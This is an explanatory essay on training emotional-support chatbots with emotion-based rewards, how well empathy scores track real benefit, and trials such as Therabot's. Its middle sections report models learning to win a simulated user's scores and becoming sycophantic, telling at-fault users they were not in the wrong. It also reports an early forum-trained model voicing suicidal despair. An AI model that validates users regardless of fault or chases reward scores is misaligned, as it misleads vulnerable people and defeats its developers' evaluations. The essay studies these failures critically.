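Training makes the replies in the last conversation more likely and those in the first two less likely. The third conversation has almost no effect because its score is exactly the average. Dividing the scores by 100 doesn't change the advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

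These advantages are relative. Four conversations that ended at 10, 13, 14 and 19 would have the same four advantages, even though the simulated user stayed miserable in all of them. The comparison is also limited to what the model tried. If none of the four conversations contained an uncomfortable question, the model can't learn from them whether asking one would have worked better.

The term "emotion advantage" comes from *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same kind of comparison to single replies. Their system, LUSTER, handles practical tasks such as finding and booking a place. It writes several alternative replies at the same point in the conversation, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. To calculate a reply's emotion advantage,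 Feng and colleagues subtract the average value of the alternatives from the reply's value, then divide the result by the alternatives' standard deviation. They discard any set in which every reply produces the same emotion, because there is nothing to compare.

Feng and colleagues also tested emotion as the only reward. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the average sentiment of simulated users rose from 0.327 without emotion training to 0.404 with it, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. Errors in the replies, such as missing or invented details, also became more common. When the researchers rewarded task completion as well, the share of completed tasks was 58.0 percent and sentiment was 0.352, both higher than without emotion training. The emotion reward alone did not always reduce task completion, and slightly improved it with a different model, Phi-3.5-mini.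 Developers of a booking system can check whether it made the right booking, but developers of a support chatbot have no such check to use alongside the emotion score.

### How much the scores rose

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. They tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses SAGE's emotional support conversations, and on casual chat with simulated users. The "thinking" versions write out a plan for their response before each reply.

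| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO without thinking | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO without thinking | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 79.9 | 80.9 |

PPO produced both the best and the worst of the trained models on the Sentient Benchmark, while GRPO's results varied less. In the best model, training reduced the share of support conversations that ended with a score below 10 from 76 to 9 percent. It only slightly reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, from 77.8 to 76.6 percent.

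A small open model matched GPT-4o in support conversations, the kind it had trained on. It also improved in casual chat but remained almost 19 points behind GPT-4o, and 30 percent of its casual chats still ended with a score below 10. At least part of what it learned seems specific to the support scenarios.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to rate each version's style from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), and the best model moved from strongly solution-focused to +4.08. Praise and deep empathy became much more frequent, while advice stayed rare. The researchers see this as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and report that the little advice the best model gave had begun to raise emotion scores instead of lowering them. But half of the simulated users wanted reflection, analysis or advice, so the hidden goals alone don't explain such a large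 shift.

### Whether the emotion score is verifiable

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because consoling somebody has no correct answer to check against. Wang and colleagues use "verifiable" in a weaker sense, meaning that the simulator derives each score through fixed steps from the persona, the goal and the conversation, and records its reasoning for anyone to read. They argue that this makes the score more transparent than the output of a trained reward model, and that varied simulated users make it harder for a model to earn rewards by exploiting one user's tastes.

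Both are real advantages, but someone who reads the reasoning can confirm only that the score follows from the script. The training does not test whether a real person in that situation would have felt better.

The test has the same limitation because, by default, DeepSeek-V3 plays the user in both training and evaluation. Although the 100 test scenarios are new, the same model's reactions determine the score, so Qwen's 79.2 partly measures how well it learned to get high scores from DeepSeek-V3.

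Wang and colleagues built a more demanding simulated user, which reveals less and requires the model to address the user's hidden goal. The best model scored 79.2 with the default user but 59.6 with the demanding one. They describe the default user as more receptive and say it may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal. When both users received the same set of replies, the default user's emotion rose after 52.4 percent of them, compared with 33.1 percent for the demanding user. Training with the demanding user produced worse results, even when Wang and colleagues tested the resulting model with that same user (44.7). They suggest that a demanding user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

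Defenders of the simulator cite a strong correlation of 0.82, reported by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, between its emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper understands and accepts a client. No human client filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 rated the simulated users' written inner thoughts against 12 statements from a short version, and it was also the default simulator that had produced those thoughts. The correlation shows that the emotion score is consistent with the accompanying text. Validating the score against human experience would require people to talk to the same chatbots and complete the inventory themselves.

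Zhang, Ma and colleagues also point out that their rankings differ from those of Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Arena but fourth in their rankings. They conclude that SAGE measures a social ability that general votes don't capture. They may be right, but the rankings would also differ if the simulator's ratings didn't reflect those of real users.

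The training goal would still be a problem if the simulator were perfectly realistic. The prompt tells the model that it is chatting with a friend and that its aim is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". Improving mood concerns only how the friend feels at the moment, and a closer relationship could work against long-term wellbeing if the friend sees less of other people. The reward is fixed when the conversation ends, so it doesn't reflect anything that happens to the user afterwards.

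### The mix of simulated users

The choice of simulated users matters, as does the model that plays them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained the same Qwen model in RLVER's environment with GRPO, but used a different model to play the users. Between runs, they varied only the share of users who secretly want validation, from 0 to 50 percent. They put RLVER's share at 24.6 percent, which matches the combined share of the 66 users who want to hear that they are not at fault and the 57 who want praise.

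They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of the posts. Before training, the model sided with 34 percent of the posters readers had blamed, meaning that its reply said they were not in the wrong and named no fault. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34 to 36 percent. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

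The model still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Asking for honesty made little difference. In runs with about a quarter or half validation-seekers, the increase was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't ask.

The hidden goals help to explain this. A user's opening message only weakly indicates what they want, so the model learns one way of responding to everyone. Among users who wanted reflection or analysis, the share the model told were not in the wrong rose from 71 to 92 percent during training. Few of the alternative conversations in a group challenged the user, so the training seldom had a candid one to favour. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues stated the user's goal in words during training, the model sided with nearly all the users who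 wanted validation and less often with the others. They don't regard this as a solution, because real users rarely say that they want validation.

This is strong evidence about one training setup, but not about support chatbots in general. Most of the runs used a single base model, and a Reddit vote is only one community's opinion of who was at fault. Language models judged the replies, though they closely matched two human annotators on a sample. The effect was also smaller in the GRPO-trained version of RLVER that Wang and colleagues released. That model sided with at-fault posters who asked for honesty 3 to 6 points more often than the original Qwen did, depending on the judge.

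### Newer rewards

One possible remedy is to replace the emotion score with a model's rating of the whole conversation, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried in a further test. The model wasn't given the user's hidden goal or the emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with half validation-seekers and training with none shrank from 17 to 13 points. The model could still read the users' pleased replies, which probably raised its ratings.

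*MICA* (2026) changes what earns the reward. RLVER's reward depends on the score at the end of the conversation, which makes it hard to determine which reply helped. *MICA* represents the simulated user's unmet needs for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy as three coordinates, x, y and z. At (0, 0, 0), every need has been met, and the distance from that point is:

distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

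Each reply earns a reward equal to the amount by which it reduces the user's distance from the origin. For example, if a user starts at (3, 4, 0), the distance is 5. A reply that moves her to (3, 0, 0) reduces the distance to 3 and earns 2, while a reply that leaves her where she was earns nothing. The model can therefore learn from one good message in a conversation that otherwise went badly. But the coordinates are still a simulator's estimates, and the model is rewarded for reducing the user's need for empathy, not for solving the problem that caused it.

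*Evolving Support Priorities* criticizes written grading criteria that keep the same priorities throughout a conversation. A user may want reassurance first, then understanding, and finally practical guidance, so fixed criteria will reward the wrong kind of support at some point. This comes closer to how the woman's needs changed between the night she lost her job and two months later, although the paper deals with changes within a single conversation.

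### Hume AI and the reactions of real people

A company can also train a dialogue system on the reactions of real people. Hume AI, which developed the continuous emotion scores for voices and faces, launched its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) in March 2024. EVI analyses the user's tone of voice as well as the words, and adjusts what it says and how it sounds. Hume has described EVI in its developer documentation as aligned with wellbeing, on the grounds that the company trained it on human reactions to optimize for positive expressions such as happiness and satisfaction.

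In January 2026, *Wired* reported that Alan Cowen, Hume's founder and chief executive, and about seven of its engineers were joining Google DeepMind under a licensing agreement. Hume would continue as a separate company under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger.

The documentation names wellbeing as a target but gives no reward formula, no description of whose reactions Hume used, and no results for users weeks later. Using real voices does avoid one weakness of RLVER, because people react for themselves instead of following a script. But a satisfied tone is at best a sign of momentary mood, and the model would be rewarded when a user who has learned to sound cheerful on the phone did so, however they felt.

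## Do conversations that score well on empathy help the user?

A developer who trains on empathy grades, strategy labels or satisfied voices assumes that a conversation that scores well is good for the person having it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Annotators can recognise good support when they read it.
2. Replies with the labels of good support make users feel supported.
3. Feeling supported improves the user's state.
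4. A model whose replies earn the same labels has the same effect as a person.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each step worked in 80 percent of conversations, independently of the others, a good label would lead to a user who is better off in only about 41 percent of conversations (0.8⁴).

### Whether observers recognise good support

The premise about annotators has the most evidence. Some of it comes from Lend an Ear, a website where people practise comforting a language model. For *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) recruited 968 people in the United States, who each held three four-minute chats with GPT-4o. The model played someone with one of five troubles, such as a lost job or the death of a parent. This produced 2,904 conversations and 33,938 messages, about half of them written by the participants.

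GPT-4o was also the model judge and scored each participant on six behaviours. Participants gained points for encouraging the partner to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing emotions. Before training, scores ranged from −11 to 12.

To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 other people pairs of conversations about the same trouble and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, the raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They chose it 73 percent of the time when the gap was five points and 93 percent when it was ten. Untrained readers therefore tend to agree with the judge when the gap is large, but small differences in score mean little.

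*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each post had two human replies, including the one with the most votes. The 161 raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, worked in jobs such as teaching, therapy, personal training and human resources. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be. The raters found both models' replies more effective, clearer and more supportive than the human replies with the most votes.

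Raters scored GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-5, then the newer model, on every quality except sycophancy, where they judged GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. These scores are limited evidence for GPT-4o, because when the same raters ranked the replies, the two models did not differ significantly, either overall or for long-term benefit. The comparison also involved fewer people than the paper's total of 210 participants, which includes 49 from a second study that didn't test GPT-5's advice.

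In that second study, a language model revised human replies and GPT-4o replies, either freely or according to comments from the first group of raters. The new raters most often favoured the freely revised human replies when asked which version was best overall, but favoured the freely revised GPT-4o replies when asked to imagine someone following the advice for several months. Length may also have mattered, because the freely revised human replies averaged 317 words, while the human replies revised according to comments, which came last in both rankings, averaged 120.

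Annotators can therefore recognise good support if "good" means what other readers would choose when asked the same question. It is harder to say whether they can recognise what helps, because the advice raters could only guess what following a suggestion for several months would do, and the Lend an Ear raters were guessing how a reply would make somebody else feel.

### Learning to sound empathic

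Lend an Ear was also a randomised experiment in teaching people to write empathic messages. Between chats, some participants received no feedback, some watched two short videos by a communication coach, some received personal feedback from GPT-4o, and some had both.

| Training | Gain in overall score, in standard deviations | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | 2.9% |
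| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% |

"Reliably" means by more than measurement error would explain. One standard deviation is 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the conversation after a gain of that size about two thirds of the time, but their regression implies a figure closer to 58 percent.

Because participants were randomly assigned to their training, the coaching must have caused most of the difference between the groups. Conversations stayed at about 200 words, so participants raised their scores by changing what they wrote rather than by writing more. In conversations about work, advice-giving fell by 5.1 percentage points among people with the AI coach, and encouragement to say more rose by 3.1 points.

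The experiment also produced a taxonomy of what people say when they try to comfort someone. The researchers split the participants' messages into 29,520 sentences and used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each sentence with a few features out of many, to find 128 recurring themes. They grouped these under four headings:

- Affective empathy, or sharing an emotion: 25 percent of messages.
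- Cognitive empathy, or recognising and understanding it: 27 percent.
- Motivational empathy, or showing care and a willingness to help: 26 percent.
- Misattuned messages, such as "You just need to move on": 22 percent.

People's general empathy, as measured by questionnaires, explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their scores. After their chats, 87 percent of participants believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model judge's ratings agreed in only 9 percent of cases. Kumar and colleagues call this the silent empathy effect, and conclude that expressing empathy is a skill separate from feeling it. If so, a chatbot could learn to express empathy without feeling it. But the gap could also mean that the six behaviours miss some of what kind people do, such as offering the woman a lift to her interview.

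GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and judged them, and the coach taught the same six behaviours that the judge scored. The raters' choices make it unlikely that this arrangement alone explains the gains. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to play people who wanted to feel heard and understood, so advice was unlikely to be the right response. A real person who has just lost her job may want somebody to listen, or may want to know when her benefits claim is due. Lend an Ear can show that people quickly learn to write in a way that observers recognise as empathic, but not that such writing comforts anyone, because the participants were writing to GPT-4o.

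### What help-seekers said about their supporters

ESConv does have human recipients, and their star ratings record whether they thought the supporter's latest messages had helped them feel better. In the original collection, 50.6 percent of the 6,213 ratings were five stars and 29.9 percent were four. Wan and colleagues give the combined share in the larger, current version as 79.9 percent. (They write "above 4", but can only mean four or more.)

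These ratings reflect well on the supporters but are poor training data, because about 80 percent of them are four or five stars and a program could predict that without reading the conversation. The average rating rose from 4.03 in the first third of a conversation to 4.30 in the second and 4.44 in the last. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the supporters' training worked. It may have, but help-seekers may also have become more generous as they got to know their supporter, and the filter had removed abandoned conversations.

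If empathy labels capture what makes people feel supported, a judge who applies them should give high scores to the supporters whom help-seekers found empathic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tests this on 65 ESConv conversations, using a model judge that graded each one on eight or nine criteria. The judge's average grade correlated with help-seekers' post-chat ratings of the supporter's empathy at 0.17 or 0.19, depending on the number of criteria, and with their ratings of the relevance of the supporter's messages at 0.30 or 0.33. According to the paper, two people's ratings of a conversation's quality typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.5, so the judge was about as good as a person on relevance and worse on empathy.

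With 65 conversations, a correlation of 0.17 is not reliably different from zero. The clustering of ratings also lowers the correlation, because even an excellent judge can't reproduce differences that the help-seekers didn't record. The low figure is therefore only weak evidence that the judge's grades don't correspond to people's experience, but it also provides no evidence that they do, which a developer who relies on such a judge needs.

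### Whether people felt better afterwards

Help-seekers in ESConv also rated the intensity of their negative emotion before and after the conversation. The average fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, and Liu and colleagues say this shows that the support was effective. *FADO* (2022), which introduced a system trained on ESConv, reports that the intensity fell in more than 88 percent of its training conversations and draws a similar conclusion.

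A drop of 1.9 points is large, but an improvement of at least one point was among the criteria for keeping a conversation, and such a rule can inflate the average drop. Suppose 100 people chat to no effect, and by chance 25 then rate their emotion one point lower, 50 rate it the same and 25 rate it one point higher. The average change is zero, but a researcher who keeps only the people who improved will report a drop of one point.

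But the filter can't account for most of the drop in ESConv. It rejected 289 of the 1,342 conversations that were complete and long enough. Even if the people in those 289 had not improved at all on average, the average drop across all 1,342 would still be about 1.5 points.

Liu and colleagues corrected some of the help-seekers' emotion scores. In 130 conversations, the scores showed no improvement in emotion, but the other criteria were met. On review, the researchers decided that most of these help-seekers had read the scale backwards and given high numbers for feeling good. They based the corrections on the star ratings and written comments, and kept 92 percent of the conversations. Their explanation is plausible, but they looked for this mistake only where the scores showed no improvement, so a help-seeker who felt worse and misread the scale would have counted as a success.

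ESConv's main limitation is that it has no comparison group. People whose distress begins at 4 out of 5 have more room to go down than up, and strong emotions tend to fade over the length of an average chat, which was 23 minutes. About a quarter of the help-seekers were describing an earlier problem, so their distress may have come partly from recalling it for the survey. Some help-seekers might also have felt better after an ordinary conversation about something like films. To find out how much the support contributed, researchers would have to assign some people to an ordinary conversation or a waiting period.

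### Warm replies and easy cases

Studies of human counselling offer larger samples and include people in more serious trouble. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016), by Tim Althoff and colleagues, analysed 80,000 conversations that hundreds of counsellors held over a year on a text-message service for people in crisis, including people with suicidal thoughts. It measured outcomes with a follow-up survey of the people who had written in. The more successful counsellors conducted conversations in measurably different ways from the less successful ones. In particular, they were more sensitive to how a conversation was going and adjusted to it.

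This is some of the better evidence that what a supporter writes is connected to how the other person feels afterwards, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to reward single replies. EPITOME grades one reply to one post, so a counsellor who notices that reassurance has stopped working and tries something else may get the same grades as one who doesn't.

The link between warm replies and improvement is also a correlation. People with milder problems may be easier to reply to warmly and more likely to improve whatever reply they get. The invented figures below describe 200 conversations in which warmth has no effect. Seventy percent of people with milder problems improve, as do 30 percent of people with more severe problems, whether or not the reply is warm.

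| | Improved after a warm reply | Improved after another reply |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Harder problems | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All conversations | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

In the bottom row, the rate of improvement is 24 percentage points higher with warm replies, entirely because supporters are warmer to people with easier problems. Someone who saw only that row would wrongly conclude that the warm replies caused the difference.

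Comparing counsellors instead of conversations reduces this problem, because each counsellor talks to many people and the easy and hard cases tend to even out. The cases won't even out if the service sends its hardest ones to its best counsellors, or if people who felt worse were less likely to answer the survey. Within a conversation, a person's improvement can also cause the counsellor's warmth. When a person writes that she feels a bit calmer, the counsellor will probably answer more warmly, so the warm reply comes before the good outcome even though she had already begun to improve.

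Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to develop EPITOME for peer-support forums, where outcomes are even harder to observe. Someone who posts about an anxiety attack may thank the supporter, post again or stop posting, and a person who stops posting may have recovered or given up on the forum.

In many cases, feeling supported probably makes people feel better for a while. Evidence from ESConv and crisis counselling suggests this but does not measure the size of the effect. Neither source followed people long enough to show whether their lives improved.

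### The same words from a chatbot

The least supported premise is that a model whose replies earn the same labels as a person's will have the same effect. Researchers can test part of this premise by keeping a message the same and changing only its stated author. Kumar and colleagues summarise earlier experiments of this kind, in which people rated language models' messages as more empathic than human ones when they didn't know the source, but recipients of the models' messages felt less heard when they believed an AI had written them.

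A study in *MIS Quarterly*, which co-author Ayabakan (2025) describes on his university page, found something similar for mental health screening. In four experiments, with nearly 2,000 participants according to TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, participants read the same text messages between a therapist and an imaginary client with depression. Some were told that the therapist was human and others that it was a chatbot. Participants found the chatbot more judgmental, although people often assume that chatbots spare patients the fear of being judged. This perception made them less willing to use the service, disclose information and follow its recommendations.

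Only the supposed author differed, so the attribution must have caused the difference. The researchers then interviewed 41 people to find out why. According to Temple University's *study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025), the interviewees thought a chatbot couldn't understand them deeply or validate their feelings because it has no human experience. By "judgmental" they meant that the chatbot reached a judgment before it understood the problem.

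These participants were reading about somebody else's screening, which is meant to end in an assessment. People who choose to confide in a chatbot may react differently, and may come to trust one they have used for months. Still, 74 percent of participants in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) said they would prefer a human therapist to a language model if they needed support, even though participants rated models' answers about as highly as those of professionals.

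The advice study is a partial exception. Its raters correctly suspected that AI had written many of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 replies, but still ranked them above the human ones. But the researchers asked about AI only after the ratings were done, and the raters were judging advice for a stranger. One possible explanation for the ranking is that the source matters less to people who want a plan than to people who want somebody to listen. If so, the woman might accept a chatbot's list of questions for her next interview but find its sympathy hollow.

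Models also repeat themselves more than people do. Kumar and colleagues compared their human participants with four models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8, which each played the supporter in 100 conversations. The models scored well. But when the researchers compared each message with the most similar one from another conversation, the models' average novelty scores were only 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.44 for a random selection of human conversations. Scores for single conversations don't measure this repetition, but a user who hears nearly the same sympathetic sentence every week may notice and stop believing it.

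Developers often estimate a model's effect on users instead of observing it. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) uses a predictor, based on GPT-4o-mini and developed from ESConv's ratings, to estimate how strong a simulated help-seeker's negative emotions are after a conversation. The predictor's correlation with the real ratings is 0.345, so it accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in how people said they felt. Those ratings came from people who had been talking to other people, so the predictor can't reflect any difference that talking to a chatbot makes.

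Ryan Raimi, who worked with Ayabakan on the screening study, told TechTarget that chatbots should stop telling users that they know how they feel, because they don't. He thinks they should admit that they haven't had the experience and then pass on what has helped other people. EPITOME gives a point to "I understand how you feel" and none to information, so training a chatbot to raise its EPITOME score would reward the kind of sentence that Raimi wants to remove.

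## What trials with users have measured

Researchers can give people a chatbot and ask them how they are doing before and after using it. Most of these studies assign people to groups at random, so the groups start out alike apart from chance, and a reliable difference at the end comes from whatever the researchers varied. Some varied whether people had a chatbot at all, some varied the topic of conversation, and one large trial varied how warmly the chatbot behaved. The effect of training on emotional data is much harder to isolate.

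Suppose that the woman who lost her job scores 16 on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire. She talks to a support chatbot most evenings and scores 8 two months later. Very roughly, her improvement has five parts:

improvement = passing time + attention and hope + conversation with a chatbot + talking about the problem + emotional training

Real causes don't add up so neatly, but the sum shows what each comparison can remove. People on a waiting list also have two months to recover, so subtracting their improvement from hers removes the effect of time and leaves the other four parts. People who talk to the same chatbot about gardening also get the attention and the conversation, and they use the same trained model, so comparing them with her shows only what talking about the problem adds. To find out what the emotional training adds, researchers need a comparison with people who talk about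 the same problems to a version of the model without that training.

### How Therabot got its training data

Of the systems with a published trial, Therabot has the clearest connection to purpose-made emotional data. Psychiatrist Michael Heinz and clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began building this therapy chatbot at Dartmouth College in 2019, according to Valley News (2026). On the mental-health podcast Depresh Mode (*Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025), Jacobson said two sets of training data failed before the team found one that worked.

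The researchers started with messages from online peer-support forums, the kind of source Sharma and colleagues used for their empathy grades. Forums seemed promising because studies had linked them to better mental health, for instance among cancer survivors. Jacobson recalls that when the researchers told the resulting model they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it felt depressed every day too, had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. On a forum, one message about depression often follows another, and the model had learned to continue the pattern.

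The team then trained a new model on transcripts of psychotherapist training videos. It answered the same question with "Mm-hm". Within a few turns it would tell users that their problems came from their relationship with their mother, even though nobody had mentioned her. Only about 1 in 10 of its replies was both personalised and acceptable.

After that, the team wrote its own training data. Experts wrote a patient's message and the reply they wanted Therabot to give, using methods that had worked in randomised trials of psychotherapy. A second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training set. Jacobson says more than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on this work. About six months before ChatGPT launched, 9 in 10 of Therabot's replies met the standard.

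Jacobson told Crisis Now that this process changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He contrasted it with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up a relevant document and adds it to the prompt. The published trial describes Therabot as fine-tuned, and Jacobson describes starting with existing generative models, although the Valley News article says that Dartmouth trained its model "from scratch". The dialogues are probably the part that the team made from scratch.

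The rise from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 is good evidence that the choice of emotional data affects the replies, but part of the rise may be due to improvements in the available language models between 2019 and 2022. Experts judged the text of the replies, not their effect on patients. Nobody gave some patients the forum-trained model and others the expert-trained one, which would have been unethical after that first reply about depression.

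### Therabot against a waiting list

Heinz and colleagues published the trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research, reports that 142 had major depressive disorder, 116 had generalised anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. These groups overlap because many participants had more than one problem. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that 106 people received Therabot and the other 104 were put on a waiting list for comparison. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for the next four.

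After four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score among participants with depression had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, it had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more in the Therabot group.

The widely quoted figures for Therabot are reductions of 51 percent in depression symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety and 19 percent in eating-disorder symptoms. These are average changes among people given the chatbot, without subtracting the improvement in the waiting-list group. By the eighth week, that group had improved more than half as much as Therabot's users. The groups differed by 3.71 points on a 27-point depression scale, which is less than the five points that separate mild from moderate depression but still a worthwhile gain for a stand-alone app.

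Heinz and colleagues put the effect on depression at 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. Another method gives a smaller effect. Individual changes in PHQ-9 score had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and dividing the 3.71-point difference between groups by 6 gives about 0.6.

Jacobson considers the results comparable to those of the best outpatient psychotherapy, which takes longer. No group in the trial saw a human therapist, so his comparison is between studies with different patients and control groups. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Therabot was built, calls for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length and for an active control, a group that spends similar time and attention on something else.

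People on the waiting list were free to start therapy or medication if they could get it, so in that respect the trial realistically compared Therabot with what people would otherwise have done. But they also knew they were waiting, and somebody who expects an app in two months may put off looking for a therapist. Somebody who already has the app may report feeling better partly because they expect it to work. Either effect would widen the gap between the groups even if Therabot's replies didn't help.

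The treatment also included oversight by staff, who stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The 95 percent of the group who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days and spent just over six hours with it. They rated their therapeutic alliance, the sense of trusting a therapist and working towards a shared goal, about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Some gave the chatbot a nickname or wrote just to check in on it, and Heinz told Valley News that some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

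The trial is fairly strong evidence that adults with these symptoms improve more over two months with a supervised Therabot than without one. It can't show how much the expert dialogues contributed, because it didn't compare Therabot with an ordinary chatbot that had the same daily prompts and attentive staff. If that chatbot had done equally well, the 100,000 hours of writing might have made Therabot safer or more predictable without making it more effective. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies.

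### Flourish and its small gains

The Flourish trial, like Therabot's, tested a purpose-built app. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the Flourish app or a waiting list for six weeks. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, begins with an emotion check-in, holds a short conversation and recommends an activity such as writing in a journal, complimenting someone or taking a walk. Students also earn badges and get a weekly mood report.

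Cachia and colleagues describe Sunnie as a workflow built on various large language models. Their description covers how the app coordinates its models and gives no reason to attribute the results to training on emotional data.

By the sixth week, students with the Flourish app reported more positive affect than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but slightly faster with the app. The standardised coefficients for the difference between groups over time were very small, at −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Most of the fall in loneliness apparently came from students settling in, but without a control group all of it would have been attributed to the app.

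Psychological flourishing stayed level among students who used the app and declined marginally among those who didn't. Negative affect, depression, anxiety and stress did not differ reliably between the groups, possibly because the students weren't selected for distress and those with the app used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

The results are also fragile. Cachia and colleagues list 11 outcomes in their main summary, and the significant ones have p-values between 0.013 and about 0.05. None would pass a strict correction for testing 11 outcomes, which requires a p-value below 0.0045. That correction is harsh when outcomes overlap, as these do. A second trial by researchers with no stake in the app would be more useful than any reanalysis. Two of the current trial's researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

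Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that because their control group was a waiting list, they can't rule out effects of general engagement, such as feeling supported or wanting to please the researchers. They also suspect that the social benefits came partly from activities that encourage students to interact with other people. If so, students benefited partly from acts such as complimenting a roommate, and training Sunnie better would change little.

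### Personal advice compared with talk about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the participant's health, career or relationships. Across these eight, the researchers varied how much GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for actionable advice and whether they included the participant's personal details. In the ninth, which served as an active control, participants talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies.

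Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people in the eight advice conditions said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, which also received advice from GPT-4o, but about hobbies, 59.5 percent said the same. Within the advice conditions, including personal details in the prompt raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice.

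The researchers combined several mood, symptom and wellbeing questionnaires, including the PANAS and the PHQ, into one score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower immediately after the conversation than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened noticeably in about 6 to 8 percent of participants, with similar rates in every condition.

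People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may have been about to feel better anyway, and Luettgau and colleagues warn against reading the difference as an effect of the advice.

The paper's title slightly overstates what its design can show. All participants talked to GPT-4o, so the trial shows that personal advice had no lasting advantage over chatting about hobbies. It can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped, because there was no group without a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues say in their discussion that the conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing, so the immediate "reduction" they report for personal advice is relative to a control group that had probably just enjoyed talking about hobbies.

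A single conversation with a member of the general public is also less likely to show an effect. People who are coping reasonably well have less room to improve than Therabot's patients did, and they talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, compared with six hours for Therabot. The contrast between Therabot's large effect and GPT-4o's lack of one is therefore not evidence that therapeutic training was the cause.

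### Journals, word games and voices

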